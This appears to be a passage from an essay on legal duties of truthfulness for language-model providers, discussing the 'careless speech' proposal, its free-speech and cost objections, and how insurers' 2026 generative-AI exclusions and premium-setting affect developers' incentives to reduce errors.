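In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) focus mainly on this type of harm. They define "careless speech" as confident, plausible output that contains small errors, oversimplifications or biased information, and they fear it will gradually degrade what a society knows. They reviewed European law and found only limited duties of truthfulness, mostly for particular professions, sectors and state bodies. The revised EU Product Liability Directive would seldom help either,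 because it compensates non-material harm only when the harm results from an injury, property damage or another listed loss.

The three researchers propose a new duty on providers of language models to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with reliable, diverse and representative sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public, especially on contentious subjects. The researchers argue that current incentives encourage developers to reduce their liability rather than make their models truthful. *How to ensure AI tells you the truth*, a review by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes the proposal as an attempt to fundamentally shift those incentives.

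One objection, on free-speech grounds, is that a state that can punish a company for untrue answers has considerable power over what people read. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and most of the justices refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. A general duty of truth would face a serious challenge in the United States, at least if courts treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Wachter and colleagues answer that no single body should decide what is true, and that the duty they propose concerns how a developer investigates and justifies claims. That reduces the threat to free speech, but a regulator would still have to decide whether a model's sources on abortion, for example, were representative enough. Public consultation could also favour majority opinion,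 which is something they criticise language models for doing.

A second objection is cost. The researchers compare truthfulness to environmental protection and public health, for which European law already restricts economic freedom. The comparison is reasonable in principle, but regulators can measure factory emissions, while the researchers acknowledge that the harm of careless speech is hard to measure. That would make it difficult to show that a particular expense was proportionate.

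The duty might also slow innovation. Reports and consultations that cost $1 million would hardly affect Google but could ruin a start-up with $2 million in revenue. The proposal covers providers of specialised models as well as general ones, so it would reach many small firms. But a firm selling a medical chatbot should arguably not enter the market if it cannot afford to check its sources.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this difficulty by imposing a narrower duty. They could require large developers to measure how often their models make false statements about people, using tests that penalise guessing, and to publish the results. No official would have to rule on a disputed question of history, and developers could no longer gain an advantage by not measuring their error rates. But this duty would do little about subtle bias or oversimplification, which worry Wachter and colleagues most.

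### How insurers have responded

Insurers' behaviour is easier to connect to the law than developers' behaviour, because insurers cover the cost of liability claims. Most traditional business policies did not mention AI. Fenwick, a law firm, says that insurers are now adding express cover for AI or, more commonly, excluding it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports that one of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from the technology. The last category traditionally includes defamation. According to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, the exclusions can apply whether a business built the AI tool or got it from someone else. A dealership that licenses a chatbot could therefore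 lose cover for a defamatory answer.

More insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions by July, but Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said it might take some time to learn how widely insurers would apply them. In September, Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. By November, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses had not checked their policies. Some insurers see an opportunity instead. AI Productivity, a technology website, describes a policy from Chaucer and other Lloyd's of London syndicates that expressly covers hallucinations and defamation claims.

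Insurance's effect on training depends on how insurers set premiums. Under half-enforced strict liability, the developer in the earlier example faces $5 million in expected damages without training. If an insurer covers all of this for a fixed premium, the developer gains nothing from training and will not pay for it. If the insurer instead tests the model and charges the expected damages, the premium falls to $2.5 million after the first $1 million spent on training and to $1.25 million after the second. The developer will then spend $2 million on training, as it would without insurance.

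An exclusion makes the company pay for its own falsehoods, but this gives it a strong incentive to prevent them only if it has the money. A firm with $500,000 in assets cannot lose $5 million, so it has no reason to spend $1 million on prevention. Its victims may also recover very little even if they win in court.

Standard general liability policies exclude defamation that the insured business commits knowing the statement is false. A damaging test report could therefore both help a claimant prove actual malice and give the insurer a reason not to pay. An insurer that required test results before offering cover would instead encourage testing, because a company that had never measured its model's errors would be unable to buy a policy.
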